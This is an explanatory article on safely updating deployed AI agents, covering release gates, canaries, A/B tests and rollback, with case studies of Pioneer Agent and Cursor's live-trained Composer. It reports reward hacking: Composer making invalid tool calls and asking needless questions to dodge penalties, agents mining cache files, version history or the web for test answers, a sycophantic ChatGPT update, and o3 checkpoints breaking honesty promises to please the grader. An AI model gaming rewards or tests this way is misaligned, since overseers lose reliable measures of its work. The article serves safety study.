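# Updating deployed AI agents: incremental fine-tuning, A/B tests and rollback as safety controls

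## What an agent update changes and how it is released or withdrawn

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls other software, for example to look up an order, issue a refund or edit a file. Companies usually update an agent after release by retraining the model on newer data, rewriting its instructions, adding tools or swapping in a different model. Any of these changes can improve the agent but can also remove safe behaviour that the earlier version had. Engineers call this loss a safety regression.

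To limit that risk, companies have adopted a routine from ordinary software. They test the new version, release it to a few users first, monitor the results, and restore the old version if something goes wrong, which is called a rollback. Engineers developed this routine mainly to catch crashes, errors and slow responses. It is less clear how well it catches an agent that has become too compliant or grants refunds too readily.

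### The parts of an agent

An agent's language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and context. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the documentation for a service on which customers build agents, treats an agent as a single versioned configuration. The configuration includes the model, the system prompt (standing instructions, separate from users' messages), the tools, connections to outside services, and "skills" (packets of specialist material). Each edit that changes the configuration creates a new version number, and the old versions stay on record. The configuration also includes permissions. In the documentation's example, the toolset's policy is "always allow", which is also the default.

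Other inventories are longer. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, adds approval policies and the packaged software the agent runs on. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write the state of an agent at step $t$ as $(\Theta_t, \mathcal{M}_t, \mathcal{T}_t, \mathcal{W}_t)$, where the symbols stand for the model, memory, tools and workflow. The subscript matters most for memory, which can change while the agent is running, without anyone releasing an update.

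Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a configuration as a tuple $c = (k, d, f, \theta, p, e)$, made up of the code, a snapshot of the data, the rules for turning data into model inputs, the weights, the prompt and the computing environment. Behaviour is a function $B(c)$ of all six, so restoring the old $\theta$ does not by itself restore the old behaviour. If the prompt and the search index have changed since, the old weights will run in an untested combination. Alenezi therefore makes the whole tuple the unit of rollback.

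Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, ran into the problem when it changed the model behind an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older model, GPT-4.1, looked up the customer's data before replying, although the prompt did not tell it to. GPT-5 followed instructions more literally and skipped the lookup. Neither the model nor the prompt was faulty on its own, and adding one line to the prompt fixed the problem.

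Changes of this kind are probably more common than retraining. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. They found that 70% used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights. Some teams kept old models running beside new ones because a new model could break workflows built around the old one. A supplier may also change a cloud model without notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends fixing the exact model version and logging it with every decision.

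### Building the new version

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers questions about late parcels and can refund up to €50. The shop has just started using a new courier, and the agent handles that courier's lost parcels badly. The developers collect 4,000 recent conversations, with corrections from support staff, and use them for incremental fine-tuning, which is further training of a deployed model on a modest amount of new data. They leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that they can attach to the model, remove from it or merge into it. After training, they save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point, which they can deploy now or restore later.

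*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Airbnb has run in which 40 support workers compared pairs of suggested replies while serving customers. The system collected annotations from more than 5,000 cases, and the time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks. Retraining starts from the previous checkpoint and mixes old data with new, which gave better document retrieval on both old and recent cases than training on new data only.

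Their results also show that an update can improve one measure and worsen another. Training on the replies that staff preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only the preferred replies that staff had actually used, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation was 0.137. The shop could easily make a similar mistake. Customers like refunds, so if the developers favour conversations that ended with a happy customer, the agent may learn to pay out without checking the tracking record.

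The developers store the checkpoint with a version record that lists its parent version, training data and settings, prompt, and tools. AWS's *Configuration bundles*, from the manual for Amazon's agent platform, describes a commercial system that keeps such records for prompts, model names and tool descriptions. Each version is a snapshot that can't be edited and links to its parent. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends separate version histories for the weights, the search index and the memory logs, with a record of which depends on which. If the 4,000 conversations turn out to contain bad data, the developers can use the parent links to find which later versions inherited the problem.

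### Tests before any customer sees it

The first check is an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of tasks. It becomes a release gate if the update must pass it to proceed. The shop's set might include customers who fail the identity check, parcels the tracking record shows as delivered, and every serious mistake the agent has made. This stage is good at stopping faults that somebody has already thought of.

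A gate accepts or rejects a configuration based on a sample. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound at level $\delta$ if the chance of accepting an unacceptable configuration is at most $\delta$. This requires more samples than one might expect. If the shop's new version passes all 300 refund cases, its true failure rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence, even if the test cases resemble real ones.

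Some evaluations can block a release, while others only track progress. OpenAI describes this division in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a ChatGPT update it withdrew. The blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while the tests for hallucination and deception were used more to follow overall progress. A bad result on a test that only tracks progress won't stop a release unless someone notices it and has the authority to intervene. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that the requirements for release include no new failures on the most serious known scenarios and no breaches on policy tests, with cost, speed and user feedback used for diagnosis.

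At Nubank, agent versions with lower failure rates offline also tended to get higher customer satisfaction in live use, across the original agent and ten later variants. This is encouraging evidence that offline scores predict live performance, but the company had used the same scores to weed out unpromising variants before launch, and satisfaction is a poor guide to rare harms. Pan and colleagues report that 75% of the teams in their study had no formal benchmarks and relied on A/B tests or expert feedback instead.

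The next stage is shadow mode, in which the new version receives real requests and produces answers and proposed actions, but only the old version's answers and actions take effect. The shop can compare the two logs and see that the new version would pay far more refunds. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which used embodied agents as its test case, found that shadow running caught 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift from policy in each run that isolated testing had missed.

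Shadow mode is especially limited for agents because the customer never sees or responds to the shadow reply, so the log shows single steps but little about where the whole conversation would have gone. The shop also has to connect the shadow version to dummy tools, or it will pay some refunds twice. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on its engineering practice, warns that when traffic is copied, two versions that share stored data can affect each other's results.

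### Release to real customers

A canary release first sends a small share of live traffic to the new version, so that a fault harms few users. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%. An operator who looks only at the overall rate may mistake that for noise, so each version has to be measured separately.

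The expected number of harmed conversations is roughly

$$H = N \cdot s \cdot r \cdot T,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations per day, $s$ the share that goes to the new version, $r$ the rate at which it causes harm and $T$ the number of days until someone withdraws it. Say the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and runs a canary at 2% for three days. If the new version pays an unjustified refund in one conversation out of 20, that makes 30 bad refunds, against 1,500 if every customer had got it at once. Thirty is also enough to notice.

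Now suppose that it also reveals another customer's address once in 10,000 conversations. The canary covers 600 conversations, so there is about a 94% chance that it ends without a case. After full release, the shop can expect one case a day. Reducing the share $s$ exposes fewer customers but also provides less evidence, and no choice of $s$ avoids this trade-off.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop the canary. For agents that can modify records, the paper suggests that shadow mode or human approval of each action may be more suitable than live execution. The shop, for example, could have staff confirm every refund the new version proposes. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), the literature on canaries deals with software and with engagement or system metrics,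 and there has been little formal study of models retrained because conditions have changed.

Google describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, but the two usually have different purposes. A canary is meant to reveal whether something has broken. In an A/B test, the company gives users the old or the new version at random and measures whether the new one does better. AWS's *A/B testing* describes how this works for agents. The system splits the traffic, keeps each session on one version, scores the sessions and reports whether the difference is statistically significant. The operator then directs traffic to the version that did better.

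An A/B test can stop a faulty update only if its scores measure the fault. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise satisfaction with its agent by passing difficult cases to human staff. The shop's faulty version would raise satisfaction even more easily, because customers who get unjustified refunds will be pleased, so a test scored only on satisfaction would favour it. Testers therefore add guardrail metrics, which must not get worse whatever else the update improves. For the shop, one would be the share of refunds paid without a look at the tracking record.

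### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring continues after full release, partly because an agent's behaviour can become unacceptable even when the agent hasn't been updated. If the courier changes the format of its tracking pages, an agent that passed every test in May may give wrong answers in July.

A rollback can be automatic. Under AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, the operator sets alarms on chosen measurements, and the service returns to the old version if one goes off during the watch period. Without alarms, automatic rollback does not work. Qi and colleagues suggest triggers suited to agents, such as a jump in rule violations, a data-leak alert or an abnormal pattern of tool calls.

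When the warning comes as complaints and odd transcripts, people have to decide whether to withdraw the update. They are slower than an automatic rollback, but they can respond to a fault for which nobody set a threshold. OpenAI withdrew its 2025 update this way. Staff first changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and the full rollback then took about 24 hours.

A withdrawal also doesn't take effect everywhere at once. On Anthropic's platform, archiving an agent prevents new sessions, but existing sessions continue. Any other agent that hands work to it keeps using the version recorded in its own configuration until someone updates that reference. A team that has to fix problems caused by withdrawn versions needs to know which ones ran, when, for how many users, and why they were withdrawn.

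### Why this should limit harm, and when it would not

The argument for using such pipelines as a safety control is that small changes are easier to understand and reverse, limited exposure keeps $s$ low, and quick reversal keeps $T$ low. Together, these should bound $H$ even when tests before release miss a problem. This assumes that the harm is measured and shows early, that the old version was safe, and that the damage can be undone.

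These controls depend on measurement, because an alarm or a guardrail metric covers only what someone chose to record. Google notes that its own calculations cover availability and leave out the impact of incidents such as a data leak. The shop could easily count refunds but might have no measure of disclosed addresses.

Some faults are too rare for a canary to catch, and others take time to cause harm. For example, fraudsters may need six weeks to discover that the agent pays out to anyone who sounds upset. By then $s$ is 100%, and several newer versions may have been built on the faulty one.

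That matters for the third assumption, because a rollback restores the parent version, including its faults. At Nubank, a new version can go forward if its scores are at least as good as the current version's. This rule is sensible for a single update, but over many updates it allows a slow decline if each version is worse than the last by too little for the test to detect. Comparing each new version with a fixed older version, or with an absolute limit, would guard against this.

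Restoring the old version does not recover money already paid or undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger, and the old version may still read memories that the faulty version wrote. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore recommends controls on the transactions themselves and compensating actions planned in advance. The shop could, for example, hold each refund for a day before paying it.

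## Pioneer Agent: automatic retraining with rollback

At the parcel shop, people choose the training data, run the tests and decide whether to release the new version. Pioneer Agent gives most of this work to a language model. The AI company Fastino Labs launched it as a product in April 2026, and *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The system improves small models that each do one narrow job, such as sorting customer requests by topic. A much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, studies the small model's failures, builds training data, retrains the small model and decides whether to keep the new version.

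The paper estimates that one repair took an hour and cost $3.48, while longer runs with three rounds of new data cost about $26 to $33. At those prices a company could retrain a model every day, so the main safeguard is the test that each new version must pass.

### From failures to training data

The process starts with a log of the deployed model's answers. A human reviewer or an automated judge has marked each one pass or fail and supplied the correct answer. The agent groups the failures by cause and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as ambiguous questions or faulty prompts. For each remaining group, it writes new inputs and tries them on the deployed model to check whether the weakness is systematic.

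The training data then has three parts:

- **Corrected examples** (40–60%) pair the failed inputs with the right answers.
- **Hard negatives** (25–35%) look like the failures but need a different answer. If the shop's agent had wrongly refused a refund for a parcel the new courier lost, a hard negative would be a similar complaint about a parcel that did arrive. Without such cases, the model might learn to refund every complaint about that courier.
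- **Replay** (10–20%) repeats examples from the model's previous training set, so that it doesn't forget the task. Whether replay also preserves a model's refusals is a separate question.

Each round of training starts from the original base model, so the new version's behaviour depends on the current dataset and not on earlier updates. Going back to the previous dataset brings back the previous behaviour, and later versions are not built on top of a faulty one.

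### Negative flips and the two-regression rule

An update can raise average accuracy and still break things that used to work. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 920. The new version may have fixed 50 of the 100 cases the old one got wrong, but failed on 30 of the 900 it got right. These new failures are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by all cases, which gives a rate of 3%. Others divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.3%.

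Negative flips are common in real updates. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models whose average accuracy had risen. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, reliably predicted which cases would flip, so testers can't safely check only low-confidence cases. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller, which is a concern for incremental fine-tuning because its gains are often modest.

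Pioneer limits negative flips directly. It looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} f(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(\pi; \mathcal{R}) \le 2,$$

where $\pi$ is a training recipe (the data, settings and learning method), $f$ is the resulting model's validation score, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a regression set of cases the old version got right. The function $r$ counts how many of those the new version gets wrong. A candidate must also score at least 0.96 on the old failures, unless the agent lowers that mark. The idea of capping negative flips is older: according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues had already written model updating as optimisation under such a cap. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, proposes a gate that examines both fixes and regressions but sets no fixed limit on either.

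Atreja and colleagues chose a count over a percentage because even one systematic regression in a live system deserves investigation, and because a percentage would allow more broken cases as the test set grew.

The drawback of using a count is that it becomes more lenient as the test set shrinks. The update that breaks 30 of 900 working cases would pass about 2% of the time with a regression set of 200 of those cases, drawn at random, and about 77% of the time with only 50. In Fastino's benchmark, the regression set is 30–100% as large as the set of failures. If a company kept to those proportions, a model with 50 known failures might face only 15 regression cases, and the gate would weaken as the model improved and had fewer known failures. A formal statistical test would require first calculating how many cases are needed.

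For repeated updates, Pioneer also requires that a candidate that reaches the pass mark cause no more than two regressions on the evaluation set relative to the previous checkpoint. Atreja and colleagues argue that this works as a ratchet, so performance never falls from one round to the next. That doesn't quite follow, because each accepted update may break two cases and is compared only with the previous checkpoint. Ten updates could each pass the check and together break 20 cases.

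### The rollback episodes

The clearest example uses CLINC150, a public collection of customer requests labelled by intent. Fastino's small model classified 84.9% of 2,999 requests correctly, leaving 453 failures. Many came from easily confused intents, such as changing an app's language and asking for a translation. The agent built 1,254 training examples and retrained the model, which then got 450 of the 453 failures right and broke one of the 198 cases in the regression set.

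One of the three remaining failures was a labelling error in CLINC150 itself. The agent added 17 examples aimed at the other two and retrained. Accuracy on the old failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, a loss of about four cases, so the agent rejected the update. A difference that small could be chance, but the agent already had a working version, so it lost little by rejecting the new one.

The paper reports an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is accuracy on all requests and the second is the share of former failures that the new model got right, so they aren't comparable. The 99.3% is probably too high, because the system trains on corrected failures and then tests on the full set of failures. The regression result is more useful for judging safety. The new model broke one case in 198, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4% at 95% confidence.

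Something similar happened when the agent trained a model from scratch on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its sixth attempt scored 72.6%. The next five attempts, which used more data or different settings, all scored lower, and the agent discarded them.

The agent rejected each version before any user received it, so the events that Atreja and colleagues call rollbacks are successes for a release gate. They give no evidence of how quickly Pioneer would notice a bad update in live use, or what damage would remain after reversing it.

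### AdaptFT-Bench and the 43-point gap

To test the whole process, Atreja and colleagues built AdaptFT-Bench, a benchmark made of artificial usage logs. It has seven scenarios covering mathematics, science questions, trivia, programming and summarising. In each, the model first trains on clean data and then receives three batches of about 500 log entries. Harmful examples make up 15% of the first batch, 25% of the second and 40% of the third.

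Some of the noise is harmless, such as typing errors that don't change the right answer. Other examples would teach the model something false. In one, "bought" in a maths problem becomes "didn't buy", but the recorded answer stays the same. Pioneer tries to remove such examples, makes up to two training attempts per batch and keeps the earlier version if the score falls. The comparison system, naive retraining, trains once on everything in each batch and always deploys the result. Its training data also includes many wrong corrections and some of the model's own uncorrected mistakes.

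| Scenario | Pioneer, clean data → end | Naive, clean data → end | Gap, clean data → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths (Qwen3-8B) | 75.9 → 81.2 | 71.6 → 64.7 | 4.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K maths (Llama 3.2-3B) | 27.8 → 34.8 | 19.8 → 14.5 | 8.0 → 20.3 |
| ARC-Challenge science | 74.2 → 78.4 | 52.9 → 55.8 | 21.3 → 22.6 |
| TriviaQA trivia | 73.5 → 76.1 | 34.0 → 33.1 | 39.5 → 43.0 |
| HumanEval programming | 89.0 → 90.3 | 74.4 → 72.5 | 14.6 → 17.8 |
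| XSum news summaries | 38.9 → 43.1 | 10.9 → 6.5 | 28.0 → 36.6 |
| SAMSum chat summaries | 35.6 → 41.4 | 21.7 → 16.8 | 13.9 → 24.6 |

The summary rows use ROUGE-2, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The others show the percentage of correct answers.

The final gap between the two systems on TriviaQA was 43 points, as Pioneer's launch announcement correctly states. The paper's abstract and Pioneer's article about the research instead describe this figure as the largest loss from naive retraining. Naive retraining lost only 0.9 points on TriviaQA, and the gap was already 39.5 points before any noisy data arrived. On ARC-Challenge, naive retraining improved accuracy. Accuracy fell most on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first noisy batch, and later partly recovered.

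Pioneer's scores could not fall, because it keeps the old version whenever a new one does worse. The naive system had no such rule. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, keeping its first version would have cut the final gap between the two systems from 16.5 points to 9.6, a reduction of about two-fifths without any better selection of data.

In another GSM8K experiment, every training example had a correct answer, so the methods differed only in which examples they used. Pioneer scored 72.2% on 572 test questions, against 64.4% for naive retraining and 71.2% for a model trained only on clean data. Pioneer's lead over the clean-data model is about six questions, which is within sampling error, so in this test ignoring the noisy logs worked about as well as learning from them selectively.

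### Measuring changes in what the system does

Counting negative flips requires a correct answer for every test case. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, propose a statistic that does not:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. $D$ is the probability that the next version chooses a different type for a request drawn from the system's normal use, $\mathcal{D}$. Testers would estimate $D$ on a regression set. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 requests, the parcel shop's new version authorised 20 refunds that the old one would have passed to staff. If nothing else changed, the estimate would be 0.02. Someone would then have to review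 those 20 cases, since a change may be an improvement.

The statistic doesn't detect changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same. If both versions answer all 1,000 questions in the earlier example, $D$ is zero even though 30 correct answers have become wrong. Likewise, refunds of €5 and €50 both count as authorising an action. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the statistic on real updates.

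### A release gate on one project

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) studied a different kind of gate over four weeks of development on a multi-agent marketing assistant used only by staff. Each time developers merged new code, the gate ran a set of test conversations and measured task success, response time, memory of earlier research, safety and whether answers cited evidence. It promoted a version that met all five thresholds, called for a rollback if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, and otherwise held the version so that engineers could investigate.

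Over 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 versions, held none and rejected two. It rejected the versions from the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any, below the 80% threshold. Both versions would have passed ordinary software tests. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found a similar problem in the coding agent Qwen Code CLI, where releases passed their functional tests but made the agent less effective or less efficient.

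Unlike Pioneer, this gate uses fixed thresholds and doesn't compare versions case by case. Fixed thresholds limit a slow decline, but a new version could still pass if task success fell from 100% to 81% in one step.

The study provides little evidence about safety. The safety score never fell below 96%, and the threshold was 95%, so removing that measure would not have changed any decision. The gate made only two rejections, both for the same reason, which is little basis for estimating how often it would catch other faults. The test bank also grew from 59 to 133 cases, which makes early and late runs hard to compare.

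The gate's verdicts also matched human judgement poorly. Two people rated 60 of the system's responses without seeing those verdicts. Agreement with the gate, corrected for chance, was 0.17 for one rater and zero for the other, where 1 is perfect. This was partly because the gate had failed 16 of the responses for being slow, which a reader can't see. But a second language model, acting as judge, also rejected 9 of the 40 responses that the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features.

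### What Pioneer's gate leaves unprotected

Pioneer's results come from models with at most about 8 billion parameters, on tasks that required a short answer or a summary. None of the models was an agent that issued refunds or edited files. The AdaptFT-Bench logs are synthetic, and the CLINC150 requests came from a public dataset that Fastino ran through its own platform. Real users might produce errors that are harder to recognise, and some would look for weaknesses.

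The agent also has considerable control over its own test. It writes much of the evaluation code and may lower the pass mark if it decides that training can't fix the remaining failures. In one run, it measured an accuracy of 11% because it had left out the required system prompt, despite explicit instructions. That mistake made the model look worse than it was, but an error that made the model look better could let a bad update through.

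The most serious gap is behaviour that the regression set doesn't cover. Pioneer samples this set from answers that passed, spread across the task's labels. Suppose the shop's regression set contained 200 ordinary questions about orders. A new version could answer all of them correctly but start giving addresses to callers who fail the identity check, and the gate would count zero regressions. Pioneer excludes attempts to manipulate the model from its training data, which stops the model from learning bad replies to them but doesn't test whether the new version still resists them. Restarting from the base model should at least prevent safety losses from building up over successive rounds.

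The judge's errors add to the problem. If the judge wrongly passes a reply that discloses an address, that reply can enter the regression set as correct behaviour, and a later version that refuses to disclose the address might then count as a regression.

Part of the remedy is to test safety separately. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes ordinary negative flips from losses of robustness to attack, because an update can cause either. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed regression suite that includes privacy and policy cases and checks for weakened refusals after every change of model or prompt. The allowance of two regressions may be acceptable for misread questions about delivery times, but it should also be cut to zero for serious harms such as disclosed addresses.

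## Cursor's Composer: retraining on live use every five hours

Pioneer tests each new version on stored cases before any user sees it. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, also trains on its customers' reactions. Its agent, Composer, reads and edits files in a programmer's project and runs commands there. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on live use and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

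The method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions, each action gets a numerical reward, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. Coding models mostly learn this way in simulated projects, where mistakes harm nobody. Cursor uses simulations too, but Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Training on live use avoids guessing how people would react, but it exposes real users to whatever the model tries.

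### The loop

Each cycle starts with the current checkpoint serving users. Cursor records how they respond and collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It then turns the responses into rewards. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on the later Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output.

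Training then adjusts all the model's weights. Because the new checkpoint may be worse in unexpected ways, Cursor runs it through evaluation suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn mostly from the company's own programming work. If Cursor finds no significant regression, it deploys the checkpoint and starts the next cycle. Jackson and colleagues mention A/B tests but no canary stage between the evaluation suites and deployment.

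Composer's loop keeps adjusting the model already in use, whereas Pioneer restarts from the base model every time, so a loss of safe behaviour in one Composer cycle can carry over into the next. There is also no LoRA adapter to detach, so a rollback means restoring a complete older checkpoint.

Restoring an old checkpoint should take minutes once somebody has decided to do it. Cursor and Fireworks AI, which runs servers for the model, built a system that sends only the changed weights to the servers, and live retraining uses the same technology. According to the interview, sending the weights usually takes under a minute, and the servers pause for about 30 seconds to swap them.

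### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor first used live retraining on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

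$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so Tab does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

To raise the average reward $J$, training estimates how to change the weights $\theta$ from a standard formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward. A positive reward shifts the weights to make the action more likely, and a negative reward shifts them to make it less likely. The average covers on-policy data, meaning actions the model chose with its current weights.

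After an update, the old data come from a slightly different model. Suppose Tab often suggested deleting comments, users rejected these suggestions, and an update nearly eliminated them. Training again on the old rejections would make them even rarer, perhaps until Tab stopped suggesting even the deletions users wanted. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping Composer's data fresh, saying that older data increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

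Cursor therefore needs new data after each update, and it can make many updates only if it deploys and collects data quickly. For Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the improvement came mainly from withholding unwanted ones.

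### What Cursor measured

Cursor reported that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These appear to be relative changes, so if 20% of requests had previously drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, the new share would be about 19.4%. Cursor gave no starting rates or margins of error.

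None of the three metrics measures safety. If nobody notices a security hole in an edit, the edit will stay in the codebase and the user will have no reason to complain. Rollback is also limited, because restoring an older checkpoint does not remove the code that the faulty one wrote. The better an agent does on the first metric, the more of its code stays in the codebase.

The published evaluation suites mostly test usefulness, so they may not fill this gap. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists tests of how well the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, writes code and responds to interruptions, and whether it avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question. The last two have some bearing on safety, because users need to be able to stop an agent and limit what it changes. The report describes no test of whether Composer would leak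 a password, delete data or help write malware, though Cursor may run such tests without publishing them.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or work in the terminal. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty for failing.

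To see why this worked, suppose the reward is 1 for success and -1 for failure (Cursor has not published the real values). On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an average reward of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. A discarded example contributes nothing to the formula above, as if its reward were zero. Training therefore made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, other actions became more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company discovered the problem.

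In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could be penalised for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged further questions. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

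In both cases Composer had learned to avoid the task without a penalty. Tab can do something similar by showing nothing, which earns zero reward, but its designers wanted it to stay silent when it was unsure. A programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug needs an attempt or a good reason for the delay.

If correcting the second fault penalizes questions too heavily, the agent has an incentive to make risky edits without asking. A stable editing rate could hide this, because the agent might ask less often before deleting a database and more often before renaming a variable. To detect this, Cursor would have to measure separately how often Composer asks before actions that are hard to undo.

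### Whether live users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including errors in how Cursor collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object if it isn't, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore alerts Cursor to a problem, as a bug report would.

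This is convincing for faults that users notice and dislike. If Composer breaks a program or ignores half of a request, the programmer will probably undo the edit or complain within the hour, and that reaction can inform the next update. A simulation might lack a test for the same fault.

The two published cases support the argument less than one might expect. Cursor credits monitoring, rather than complaints, with catching the excess of questions. Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations. While training Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the company deleted features from programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. AI monitoring tools helped the company find both tricks,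 with no user involved.

Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Users can't object to a fault they don't see, such as a password written to a log file or a security hole that an attacker finds three months later. Other faults may please users, so live feedback can reward the agent for them. For example, an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test, or agree with a bad design and build it quickly. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for flattering users, after adding their thumbs-up ratings to the reward used to train it.

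The evaluation suites are a separate check, but models can game those too. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes agents that searched a project's version history for the solution to a test task, or looked online for copies of public tests that included the answers. Cursor responded by removing the history during tests and restricting internet access. It also relies on CursorBench, whose tasks are private and, according to Robinson, come mostly from code held out of training.

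### When the model learns to please the grader

In each of Cursor's two cases, the model exploited a specific flaw. A more general worry is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards, and to produce that even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded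 finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference.

In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
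|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints also favored the grader over users and developers more than earlier ones did, though the effect was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

A reward-seeking model may pass safety tests because it recognises what the test rewards. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against a bad behaviour may only change the model's beliefs about what is rewarded in that setting. This could apply to Cursor's repairs. After the company began to penalise broken tool calls, Composer might have learned to attempt hard tasks properly, or only that broken calls are now penalised. The broken calls would stop in both cases, so ordinary release gates could not reveal which had happened.

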